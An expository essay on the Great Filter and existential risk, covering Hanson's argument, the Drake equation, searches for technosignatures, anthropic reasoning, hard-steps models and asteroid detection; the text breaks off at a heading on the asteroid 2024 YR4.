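# The Great Filter and existential risk: does advanced technology raise or lower the chance of collapse?

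## The empty sky and the Great Filter argument

The Great Filter is whatever stops lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the idea in the 1990s. The universe has an enormous number of stars, many of them older than the Sun, yet astronomers have found no sign of such a civilisation around any of them. Some part of the path from chemistry to interstellar settlement must therefore be very hard to get past. Humanity has already travelled part of that path, and Hanson asked how much of the difficulty is behind us and how much is still ahead. His question connects astronomy to the study of existential risk, the chance of events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

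### Fermi's question

Physicists were discussing the puzzle before it had a name. Over lunch at Los Alamos one summer, Enrico Fermi interrupted a conversation about something else to ask Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York where everybody was. They laughed because they understood that he meant extraterrestrials. Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* draws on recollections he collected from the three companions in the 1980s. It settled on 1950 as the year, mostly because Konopinski remembered a recent New Yorker cartoon about flying saucers and stolen trash cans, which the magazine had printed that May. Only York recalled what came next. He said Fermi went through the probability of earthlike planets, of life on them, and of humans given life, as well as the likely duration of high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York thought Fermi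 had also offered reasons why they hadn't (interstellar flight is impossible, or never worth the effort, or technological civilisations die too soon), but he was hazy on that part.

Most people call this puzzle the Fermi paradox. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objects that Fermi published nothing on the subject and seems to have doubted the feasibility of interstellar travel rather than the existence of aliens. Gray traces the argument to Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that a migration would fill the Galaxy within a few million years, so the absence of settlers here means nobody is out there. The attribution matters because opponents of NASA's search programme once invoked Fermi's authority in the US Congress to argue for ending it. Correcting the history doesn't resolve the problem, however, as *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply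 to Gray, argues.

York's chain of probabilities became familiar a decade later, when the astronomer Frank Drake wrote a version of it to structure a 1961 meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect now. R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each such star. Of those planets, f_l is the fraction on which life starts. The term f_i is the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology. L is the number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable. Drake set R\* at one star a year, but recent estimates run from 2 to 16 (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, *The Search for Technosignatures*, 2026).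 The values of the later terms are mostly guesswork.

In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) sets the first six terms of the Drake equation to 1, an extremely optimistic assumption. The number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy (N) then equals their average lifetime in years (L). If civilisations last 1,000 years, about 1,000 exist today, one for every hundred million stars. The nearest is probably thousands of light-years away, so a silent radio sky would not be surprising. But the same assumptions produce a new civilisation every year, or some ten billion over the history of the Galaxy, which raises the question of why none of them seems to have spread.

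The Drake equation has no term for civilisations spreading through the Galaxy, an important omission because there has been ample time for it. At a tenth of the speed of light, a traveller crosses the Galaxy in about a million years. Vidal and colleagues point out that 4,500 such crossings would fit into the time since the Earth formed. Even the slower estimates, for exploring the whole disc, range from 50 million to a billion years, still less than the Earth's age.

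### What the searches have found

A technosignature is an observable trace of technology, such as a radio signal or waste heat. Radio astronomers have listened for about sixty years and, according to *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025), have no confirmed signal. The largest effort is Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million programme that began in 2015. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) reports more than 1.2 million usable pointings since mid-2022 at the MeerKAT array in South Africa alone. The programme's best candidate was a narrow signal in data from a telescope aimed at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It passed every check the team had at the time, but the team later found similar signals in data from other parts of the sky and concluded that the source was human.

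A radio search only works if somebody transmits. Waste heat is harder to avoid, because any civilisation that uses energy must release it as heat. One that surrounded stars with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson) would glow in the infrared. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, modelled the light of 129 nearby galaxies and found none whose light was better explained by a Dyson sphere component than by stars, dust and black holes. They conclude, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies host collectors catching a quarter of the starlight, which is a modest limit from a small sample. An earlier search they describe covered about three million galaxies and also found none, but it could only have detected a galaxy that was completely enclosed.

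Individual stars have produced more excitement. A Swedish-led project searched roughly five million stars and picked seven, all small and red, as candidate Dyson spheres. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of the seven with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a dusty galaxy almost exactly behind each. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in another *Project Hephaistos* paper, still have no clear explanation for the other five. I suspect background galaxies explain those too.

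Zackrisson and colleagues note that other astronomers have detected radio emission near several of the candidates, which is rare from small red stars but common from distant galaxies.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, based an argument about the human future on this absence. He first observes that life fills the niches it can reach. Species, including humans, disperse into newly opened territory. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, European competitors explored instead. Expansion requires only a few individuals to try it, even if the rest are content to stay at home.

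He then argues that interstellar expansion looks feasible. With enough wealth, we could almost build slow, self-sufficient starships now, and within a few centuries self-reproducing machines weighing less than a kilogram might make the trip much faster. Once a civilisation has spread too widely for any single disaster to destroy it, probably only another civilisation of the same kind could stop it.

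His remaining premise is that we would notice colonists because they change the places they settle. They might turn asteroids into solar collectors or take whole stars apart, and even a small amount of nuclear waste dropped into a star would visibly alter its spectrum. Yet Jupiter is intact, and simple physical processes that don't involve life do remarkably well at explaining the planets, stars and galaxies we see.

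So no civilisation has expanded in this way anywhere that we could have seen it. Hanson lays out the path that one would have to follow, without claiming that his list is complete:

1. the right star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
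8. where we are now
9. a colonisation explosion

Biologists have plausible accounts of how life got through the early stages, and technological optimists have a plausible account of the last one. If all these accounts were right, we should see signs of engineering across the sky. We see none, so at least one step must be far less likely than it looks. If that step is behind us, it is part of the past filter, and we have been lucky. If it is still ahead, it is part of the future filter, and we should expect to fail at it, as nearly everyone else has.

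### Five locks in an hour

If the filter is in the past, it is hard to explain why life on Earth seems to have advanced at a fairly steady pace. Hanson (1996) asked in *The Great Filter* why a step with an expected waiting time of trillions of years should have taken only a few hundred million.

The answer depends on what sort of step it is. A try-once step is one that a planet passes or fails within a cosmically short time, with no second attempt; forming around the right kind of star is an example. A hard step is one that evolution can attempt again and again, but whose expected waiting time exceeds the time the planet has. Hanson illustrates hard steps with a burglar's problem. You have one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error, and each lock has one more ten-digit dial than the last. You will almost always fail. In the rare hours when you succeed, the average times look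 like this:

| Lock | Expected time, with no limit | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| 2 dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 hours |

When all the locks open within the hour, the fifth takes no longer on average than the fourth, even though it is ten times harder. If a lock opens at a constant rate f, the probability density for its opening after a time t is f × e^(−ft). When the lock is very hard, ft stays tiny throughout the hour, so the exponential is practically 1 and the density is practically f whatever the value of t. Multiplying the densities for several hard locks gives a constant, so every way of dividing up the available time is equally likely. On average, the hard locks therefore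 take equal shares of that time, with another equal share left at the end.

We can therefore infer almost nothing about how hard a step in the history of life was from how quickly it happened. Whether the odds were one in a thousand or one in a trillion, survivors looking back would see much the same gap in the fossil record. Hanson read that record as having gaps of roughly 0.3 billion years and guessed that there were seven to nine hard steps.

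He then asked whether such steps could account for the whole filter. Take nine hard steps and add two try-once steps, getting the right planet at the start and not destroying ourselves at the end. If each of the eleven filters by a factor of 100, together they filter by 100¹¹, or 10²². The visible universe has some 10²¹ stars. The expected number of expanding civilisations is then 10²¹ divided by 10²², or 0.1, and an empty sky is what we should expect. For a try-once step, a factor of 100 means a 1% chance of success. For a hard step, Hanson equates it with an expected wait of about thirty billion years, a hundred times his typical gap. (That conversion is rough, since the steps share one window of time and a quick one leaves more for the others.)

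Hanson notes that the filter need not be split evenly. If the ten steps behind us each filter by a factor of only 10, then 10¹¹ planets reach our stage. None of them expands, so the odds against our doing so are around a hundred billion to one. In an earlier mailing-list message, *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) put the chance at 1 in 10²⁰ in the worst case, with the filter ahead of us.

### Why alien life would be bad news

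Hanson's least intuitive conclusion is that evidence of life elsewhere would be bad news for our future. The empty sky fixes the size of the whole filter, so anything that makes one part look smaller makes the rest look bigger. If life arose independently on both Mars and Earth, the steps up to single cells are probably easy and the improbable steps must come later, though some could still lie between microbes and people. A radio signal from a civilisation at about our level would largely rule out that possibility, because it would show that others get this far, and a nearer source would be worse news. On this view, silence is mildly reassuring, whereas people who search for signals usually justify the search by treating a detection as good news.

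The inference holds only if life began independently on Mars and Earth. If rocks carried microbes between the two planets, we would learn very little.

### Infeasible, unwanted or invisible

Critics mostly attack the premises about expansion. Interstellar travel may be too hard. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) favours a mundane explanation of this kind, in which technology has limits that also weaken the motive to explore. Hanson concedes that space between the stars may be harsher than we realise, in which case we have a good chance of surviving but little chance of leaving the solar system at any speed. The slower the top speed of travel, the smaller the filter that needs explaining. Hanson's case that interstellar travel is feasible rests on engineering sketches of craft that nobody has flown.

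Hanson is much more sceptical of the idea that advanced societies lose interest in expanding. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that civilisations either destroy themselves or outgrow territorial aggression, and others imagined a galaxy of stable, spiritual societies. Hanson calls this wishful thinking. To explain the empty sky, the loss of interest would have to reach nearly every group in nearly every civilisation and then last. But any group that kept the urge to expand would soon outnumber those that lost it. Even people absorbed in virtual worlds will want more hardware to run them on, as Hanson (1996), in another post titled *The Great Filter*, told a correspondent, and it probably takes only one person to start expanding. He allows an exception for a society with global control over reproduction, growth and ideas, which would need a strong world government.

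The remaining possibility is that civilisations have expanded in ways we cannot see. John Ball proposed the "zoo hypothesis" in 1973, suggesting that aliens deliberately leave us alone. Hanson finds it easy to believe in a few nature preserves, but hard to believe that everything visible is one. Someone would have to police all of it, because the energy of a single star could power a beacon that people like us could detect from across the universe. Crawford regards the zoo hypothesis as the only serious rival to the view that civilisations are rare, but doubts that many independent civilisations would all follow the same rules.

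In a more modest version, aliens spread without building anything large. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that failed searches for galaxy-scale energy use do not rule out quiet machines. Vidal and colleagues call Hart's conclusion flawed because we have barely looked for probes, and they cite an estimate that artefacts on Earth would be unlikely to survive more than four million years. This is a good objection to the claim that nobody has ever been here, but it is weaker against Hanson's argument. Hanson granted in 1998 that small colonies in the asteroid belt could escape notice. His evidence is that nobody has remade the stars and planets on a grand scale, and quiet probes explain that only if every expanding civilisation stays quiet for good. The filter therefore concerns visible expansion, meaning spread to other stars on a scale a distant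 observer would notice.

### When a catastrophe counts as a filter

Three terms from the study of risk are easily confused with a future filter. Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Collapse is the breakdown of civilisation, from which survivors may or may not recover.

Collapse differs from extinction because a civilisation can rebuild. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, in Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008), is Rome, which the Goths took in 410. Europe needed about a thousand years to rebuild, which is a short delay for a civilisation that might last millions of years. As Hanson noticed, the Drake equation leaves out recovery because it treats a civilisation that disappears as gone for ever.

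Extinction need not be a filter. If machines outlived their makers and settled the Galaxy, the sky would not be empty even though the makers were extinct. Similarly, a permanent tyranny that spread from star to star would be an existential catastrophe for humanity, but astronomers within range could still see it. Conversely, a contented society that stayed on its home planet until its sun died would count as filtered, even though by its own standards it had suffered no catastrophe.

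Hanson's comments on war, ecological disaster and social collapse supply the conditions that a danger must meet if it is to explain the empty sky. There are four requirements:

1. **It must strike nearly every civilisation.** A danger that destroys 99 in 100 supplies a factor of 100, when the whole filter is more like 10²¹. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological disaster, and even that would leave most of the filter unexplained.
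2. **It must strike before expansion.** A war fought after people have dispersed across the solar system would have to be able to destroy the Sun.
3. **It must allow no recovery.** Hanson compares the fall of isolated societies such as Easter Island, but asks for something much more severe, with nobody left to try again.
4. **It must leave nothing behind that expands visibly.** An ecological collapse, for instance, has to come before a civilisation can hand over to machines that do not need the ecosystem.

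A danger can fail these tests as an explanation for the empty sky and still be capable of killing everyone on Earth. A disease that wiped out one civilisation in ten, for example, would do almost nothing to explain why the sky is empty, but a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be an emergency for a civilisation deciding whether to prepare for it.

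## How much of the filter may still lie ahead

The probability that most of the Great Filter lies ahead depends on what we believed before we looked at the sky and on what else we find. A worked example shows how, using arbitrary numbers that readers can replace with their own.

### Past or future: a worked example

Suppose that before looking at the sky, you put a 50% chance on there being no filter, because every step from chemistry to starships is fairly easy. You put 40% on a filter mostly in the past and 10% on one mostly in the future. If there were no filter, we should see signs of engineering across the sky. We don't, so you rule out that hypothesis, and the other two rise in proportion to 80% and 20%. The empty sky has doubled the chance you give to a filter mostly in the future. It doesn't change the relative odds of the two remaining hypotheses, because both predict an empty sky.

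On the past-filter hypothesis, hardly any planets reach our stage, but suppose each one that does has an even chance of expanding. On the future-filter hypothesis, a billion planets have reached our stage, and each has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of expanding. With a probability of 0.8 on the past-filter hypothesis, humanity's overall chance of expanding is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, plus practically nothing from the future-filter hypothesis.

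The odds of a future filter are currently 1 to 4. An observation changes these odds only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the current odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

### Life on Mars

Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped that space probes would find Mars completely sterile. Like Hanson, he reasoned that if the early steps were easy, more of the filter lies ahead. He thought bacteria that had arisen independently of life on Earth would be disturbing, something like a trilobite would be much worse, and a vertebrate would be a "crushing blow", because the more complex the life, the fewer steps in our past could contain the filter.

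We can add his grading to the example by dividing up the probability of the past-filter hypothesis. We assign half of it to the steps up to simple cells, 40% to the steps from there to multicellular life, 9% to those from there to vertebrates, and the last 1% to those between vertebrates and us. Each discovery of Martian life rules out a past filter at the steps that life has evidently passed. Finding microbes, for instance, eliminates half the hypothesis and shifts the odds on a future filter from 1:4 to 1:2.

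| Independent life found on Mars | Past-filter hypothesis left standing | Probability of a future filter | Humanity's chance of expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing found yet | all | 20% | 40% |
| Microbes | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| Multicellular life | 1/10 | 71% | 14% |
| Vertebrate-like animals | 1/100 | 96% | 2% |

By the same reasoning, finding no traces of life on Mars would be slightly good news. Suppose that if simple life starts easily, a planet like Mars has a one-in-five chance of showing traces of it. We would then probably find nothing whether or not simple life starts easily, so a thorough search that found nothing would lower the probability of a future filter only from 20% to about 18%.

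Bostrom looked for improbable past steps, which he identified as those that happened only once and took a very long time after the conditions were in place. Complex cells with a nucleus meet both criteria, since they appeared once, some 1.8 billion years after simple cells. He thought the most likely future filter was a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always destroys its discoverer. He listed superintelligence among the possible dangers, although machines that outlived their makers might themselves expand. He also warned that a large past filter would not make us safe, because there could be a second one ahead.

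### Multiplying guesses

The worked example gave an alarming result because we started with 50%. An empty sky would barely change the views of someone who already thought life was rare, so it would give them little new reason to fear the future.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that people are usually confident the galaxy is crowded because they misuse the Drake equation. People multiply single best guesses for the factors as if they knew each one exactly. In a toy version with nine factors, all we know about each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a product of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain 100 civilisations. The chance that it contains none is then e^(−100), or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

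If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, multiply them, and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21.45% of draws. The average is still 100 civilisations, but most of that average comes from a minority of draws that produce very crowded galaxies. In many of the other draws, several factors are small at once, which makes the product so low that an empty galaxy is unsurprising.

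Sandberg and colleagues then treated the real equation the same way. They first recombined published guesses for each factor, then used their own ranges. Most of these ranges made every power of ten equally likely, and the one for L ran from 100 years to ten billion. For the origin of life they chose a far wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how much suitable chemistry a young planet has or how fast it turns into life. They centred that distribution on a generous value of one origin of life per habitable planet.

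| | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges, before the search results | 52% | 38% |
| After no detection among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| After no sign that anyone has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

("Alone" here means that the expected number of detectable civilisations is below one in the Galaxy, or below 10⁻¹⁰ per galaxy for the observable universe.)

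Their own ranges give an average of 27 million civilisations per galaxy but a median of 0.32. Despite the high average, those ranges imply a better than even chance that our galaxy has no other civilisations.

They also asked which factors we should revise, given that we see no sign of other civilizations. When a product turns out smaller than expected, most of the revision should go to the factors we know least about. The median for the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence they used, while the median for L fell by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us and that the silence is only very weak evidence of coming extinction.

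I find the first half of this argument convincing, that we don't need a future catastrophe to explain why we see no other civilisations. The second half depends more on how Sandberg and colleagues set up the problem. Their range for the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable goes no lower than one in a hundred, and their formula for missing settlers assumes that every detectable civilisation goes on to settle space. The calculation therefore leaves out any danger that stops all but one in a billion from expanding. They do say that their conclusion would change if the chance of becoming detectable were radically uncertain, or if our uncertainty about the past steps shrank below seven orders of magnitude. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would greatly reduce our uncertainty about the past steps.

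### Does our own existence count?

None of these calculations treats our existence as evidence about how common civilisations are. Bostrom explains why it shouldn't count. Whether intelligent life is common or rare, everyone who wonders about it comes from a planet where it arose. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors are there to look at the evidence. (Whether such an effect also distorts estimates from records of past disasters is a separate dispute, in which Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it does not.)

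Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, used the self-indication assumption to reach a much darker conclusion. Under this rule, the more observers a possible world contains who could be you, the more likely you are to be in it. In the worked example, the future-filter universe has a billion civilisations at our stage and the past-filter universe has about one. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 for a future filter by a billion makes it 250 million times as likely as a past one, so the starting odds hardly matter. The rule gives more weight to worlds where many civilisations reach our stage, and because we see no sign of other civilisations, nearly all of them must fail afterwards.

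The main rival is the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The number of observers in your position no longer matters, only their share of the class. If the class contains only people at our stage, that share is 100% under both hypotheses and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

The answer changes if the class also includes their descendants. Suppose an expanding civilisation has a thousand times as many members after it expands as before. Then about one person in a thousand lives at our stage if the only civilisation expands, compared with everyone if none does. The probability of a future filter rises from 20% to 33%, but humanity's chance of expanding drops from 40% to less than 0.1%. Most of the lost probability moves to worlds where life was rare and we fail to expand anyway. This is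 a version of the Doomsday Argument, the inference from our early place in history that few people will come after us.

In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace compared the two assumptions with a third, full non-indexical conditioning, which weights each world by the chance that someone in it has exactly your experiences. It usually agrees with self-indication. In her summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, she concludes that we should raise our estimate of the filter ahead under any of the three, although under self-sampling the result depends on the reference class.

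*SIA won't doom you* objects to Grace's argument on the grounds that we know roughly how old the Galaxy is. Self-indication favours many civilisations at our stage now, but if they all arose at about the same time as we did, none has had time to spread, and the empty sky is no evidence about their future. Grace's conclusion therefore also requires that if such civilisations are common now, they were already common millions of years ago. That seems plausible to me, given the age of the Galaxy.

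*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that a civilisation that survived and ran simulations of people like us could create far more observers in our position than any number of planets. A rule that gives more weight to worlds with more such observers may therefore favour worlds where a civilisation got through the filter. An infinite universe is also a problem, because it contains infinitely many civilisations like ours on either hypothesis. I wouldn't put much weight on odds of 250 million to one that come from a disputed rule and no measurements.

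### Were the steps behind us really hard?

The case for hard steps began in 1983, when the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had taken about five billion years to appear on Earth, roughly half the lifetime of the Sun. Evolution and the physics of stars have no obvious connection, so there is no obvious reason for their timescales to agree within a factor of two. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, it will appear only on the few planets where it happens to evolve before the star dies, typically after much of the star's lifetime has passed. Carter preferred the second explanation and initially proposed one or two hard steps.

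Later estimates were higher, partly because models now suggest that the biosphere, or at least land plants, will last only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. If so, we arrived 70–80% of the way through the available time. Carter revisited the count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) and asked whether the origin of life was hard at all.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each apparently happened only once. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues grant that this seems to support the hard-steps model, which predicts roughly even spacing.

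Hard steps take equal shares of the time only when averaged over many successful planets. On any one planet, their timing is random. If you cut an hour at random into five pieces, the longest piece averages about 27 minutes and the shortest 2.4. The real gaps between events are more regular than hard steps would usually produce, though five selected events are weak evidence.

Mills and colleagues propose that none of the steps was hard. An innovation may look unique because other lineages that achieved it have died out. The long waits may be due to the time Earth took to become suitable for some kinds of life, rather than to biological luck. Animals, for example, could not flourish until there was enough oxygen. As geology and life changed the surface, further steps became possible in sequence, and humans appeared once conditions allowed. The coincidence that impressed Carter would then have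 a geological cause. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

If the geological account is right, much of the past filter disappears, unless planets with a history like Earth's are very rare. Someone who accepted it should move a good part of the 80% in the worked example to the future. Mills and colleagues are not alarmed. They note that most people who search for signals are not surprised by the silence, because they have covered so little of the search space. That is a reasonable explanation for the lack of radio signals, but not for the lack of visible engineering that Hanson points to.

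Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, disagree with the geological account and propose that the filter consists mainly of two transitions, the genetic code and symbolic language. For a transition to count as a bottleneck in their sense, it must meet three conditions:

1. Symbols come to stand for functions, as stretches of DNA stand for the parts of a protein.
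2. Some machinery can read those symbols and act on them.
3. The symbols help to specify or maintain the machinery that reads them.

The third condition causes the difficulty. A cell needs working molecules to read its genes, but those genes contain the instructions for building the molecules. Neither is much use without the other, so both have to develop together. Prokopenko and colleagues model this as a game with a saddle-type equilibrium. Evolution can reach the equilibrium if it stays on a narrow path, but small deviations send it off to one side or the other. They argue that language poses a similar problem.

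They offer this as a conjecture. The model gives a reason the path might be narrow, but not the probability of getting through, which is what we need. The conjecture would still change how we should interpret a Martian fossil. If half of the past-filter hypothesis rested on language, even a vertebrate on Mars would raise the probability of a future filter only to 33%, because the fossil wouldn't show that language had evolved there.

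### Loud and quiet civilisations

Hard steps also affect when advanced life is likely to appear. The chance of completing one hard step is proportional to the time available, so the chance of completing n of them rises as the nth power of that time. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all of it should arise in the distant future, and we are strangely early.

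*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) explains humanity's early appearance by a deadline that "loud" civilisations set. These civilisations expand quickly, last, and visibly change the regions they occupy. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise and see an empty sky, so any that does see one must have arisen early.

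The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues take the power in the timing law from Earth's history, with 6 as their middle estimate. They set the birth rate by treating our own date as typical for the origin of a loud civilisation. They infer that loud civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we see none. Slow expanders would be visible as huge patches in the sky, whereas fast ones arrive soon after their light and so have already taken over most of the places from which they could be seen, leaving no chance for new observers to arise there. On these estimates, loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we would meet them in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

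Each loud civilisation would eventually control between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies. Hanson and colleagues assume an average of 10⁸ stars per galaxy, which gives roughly one loud civilisation for every 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁵ stars. The filter is still enormous, but much weaker than the factor of around 10²¹ in Hanson's original argument, because in this model the sky looks empty partly because of an observation selection effect.

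Quiet civilisations are those that never expand, don't last, or leave no visible mark. If one quiet civilisation in R goes on to become loud, R also tells us about our own chances. For the middle estimate, with quiet civilisations that last a million years, Hanson and colleagues calculate how large R has to be before we should expect even one other:

| Where the quiet civilisation is | R must exceed about |
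|---|---|
| Active anywhere at a time from which its light reaches us now | 1,000 |
| In our galaxy, at any time in the past | 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | 10,000,000 |

If humanity has a decent chance of expanding, R is small and the Galaxy has probably never had another civilisation. A confirmed signal from another civilisation in the Galaxy would suggest that fewer than one in ten million civilisations like ours become loud. Some of the others might stay quiet by choice, but Hanson and colleagues expect that many would be unable to become loud.

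The puzzle of why we appeared so early is much weaker if planets around small, long-lived stars are poorly suited to life. If there were three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 15 billion years, we are somewhere within the first 10% of advanced life to appear, which is not very surprising. Hanson and colleagues reply that life may have many routes to intelligence, including on ocean worlds that avoid most of the problems of small stars. They also wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred. Mills and colleagues have since published one, and without hard steps the timing law has no basis.

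Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use self-sampling. Self-indication would instead favour larger values of R, in proportion to their size, and so make our own prospects look worse.

### Can a plan beat a future filter?

If most of the filter lies ahead, it defeats civilisations even after they have done everything civilisations do to save themselves. The empty sky is then evidence that any precaution most of them would take doesn't work, however sensible it seems. *Future filter fatalism* (Shulman, 2012) compares guarding against such a filter to the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always planned to collect him.

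We can test this on the billion civilisations in the worked example. Suppose k of them tried some strategy and none expanded. If the strategy gave each a chance p of success, the probability that all k failed is about e^(−pk), which is below 5% once p is greater than 3/k. If half of them tried the strategy, p is unlikely to exceed six in a billion. If a thousand tried it, the limit rises to 0.3%, and if none did, we can't infer anything about p from their failures.

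So Shulman's point applies to anything common among civilisations, including knowledge of the Great Filter. Earlier civilisations could also see an empty sky and worry about it. We could expect a plan to succeed only if we had good reason to think that hardly any of them had tried it or anything as good.

*“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox* proposes choosing a strategy at random, but adds that if every civilisation did this, random choice might itself be why we see no others. Its remedy is to choose at random whether to randomise. If that idea is common, the arithmetic above rules it out too. If a billion civilisations have drawn from the same set of strategies and all have failed, the next draw's chance of success is unlikely to be more than about three in a billion.

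Precautions can still help. Shulman's argument applies only if the filter is ahead, which had a probability of 20% in the worked example. In the other 80%, no other civilisation has tested our precautions, and a good one can be as useful as it looks. If it raises our chance of expanding by ten percentage points in that case, it raises our overall chance by eight, even if it achieves nothing against a future filter. The empty sky shows only that no other civilisation visibly expanded, and their precautions may still have kept them alive.

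## Asteroid impact, a natural danger that technology reduces

Asteroid impact is the danger where it is easiest to show that precautions work. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid roughly ten kilometres wide hit what is now the Yucatán coast of Mexico. The blast killed whatever was near, but darkness and cold probably caused most of the deaths elsewhere. Dust, soot and sulphur compounds rose high into the atmosphere and blocked the sunlight. Plants and plankton could no longer photosynthesise, so the animals that ate them starved, followed by the predators. Roughly 75% of all species died out, according to *Avoiding the “Great Filter”* (Jiang, Rosen and colleagues, 2022).

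Impacts on that scale are very rare. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, collected older estimates that an object at least one kilometre wide hits Earth once every 500,000 years, and one at least five kilometres wide once every six million. An object five times as wide has about 125 times the mass but hits a twelfth as often. Impacts that raise enough dust to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about every 15 million years. It is unclear whether a one-kilometre asteroid would cause a global catastrophe.

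### Finding the asteroid first

Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* estimates that there are around 25,000 near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres wide, large enough to devastate a region. Astronomers have found fewer than half of them, but the usual estimate is that they have found about 95% of those over a kilometre.

The search for large asteroids has already reduced the risk. At one impact every 500,000 years, the chance of a kilometre-sized impact in the next century is 1 in 5,000. If astronomers know 95% of the asteroids that large, and none of those will hit us this century, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000. This estimate leaves out comets, which arrive faster and with less warning. Astronomers learned that most of these asteroids are harmless without altering the path of any, and the search would have given us time to act if one were not.

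Astronomers find asteroids by photographing the same patch of sky several times and looking for dots that move against the stars. Software links these dots into a track, and observatories send the positions to the Minor Planet Center, which collects such measurements from around the world. Astronomers then fit an orbit to the positions and project it forward to see whether the asteroid will hit the Earth.

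Ground telescopes detect reflected sunlight, which makes very dark asteroids hard to find, and they cannot observe close to the Sun. NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope, will instead detect the heat asteroids give off. It will scan the sky for at least five years from a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun. Its two detector arrays measure different infrared wavelengths, from which astronomers can calculate an asteroid's temperature and then its size. In 2005, Congress gave NASA the task of tracking such objects. Launch is planned for September 2027 at the earliest, and NASA (2026) announced in October that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready.

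Better software can also find asteroids in pictures that astronomers already have. In 2023 a program called HelioLinc3D found an asteroid about 180 metres wide in images the ATLAS survey had taken the year before. ATLAS normally needs to see an object four times in one night. HelioLinc3D needs fewer sightings per night because it assigns each dot a trial distance and speed, then checks whether dots from different nights fit a single orbit around the Sun. This method relies on geometry and heavy computation, while machine learning is more useful for recognising asteroids in images or telling them from camera faults. Kruk and colleagues (2022), in *Hubble Asteroid Hunter*, trained an image classifier on the work of volunteers who had searched old Hubble pictures for curved trails. Together, the volunteers and the classifier found 1,701 trails, about a thousand of which matched no known asteroid.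 Most of these asteroids orbit between Mars and Jupiter and are no threat to us.

### 2024 YR4

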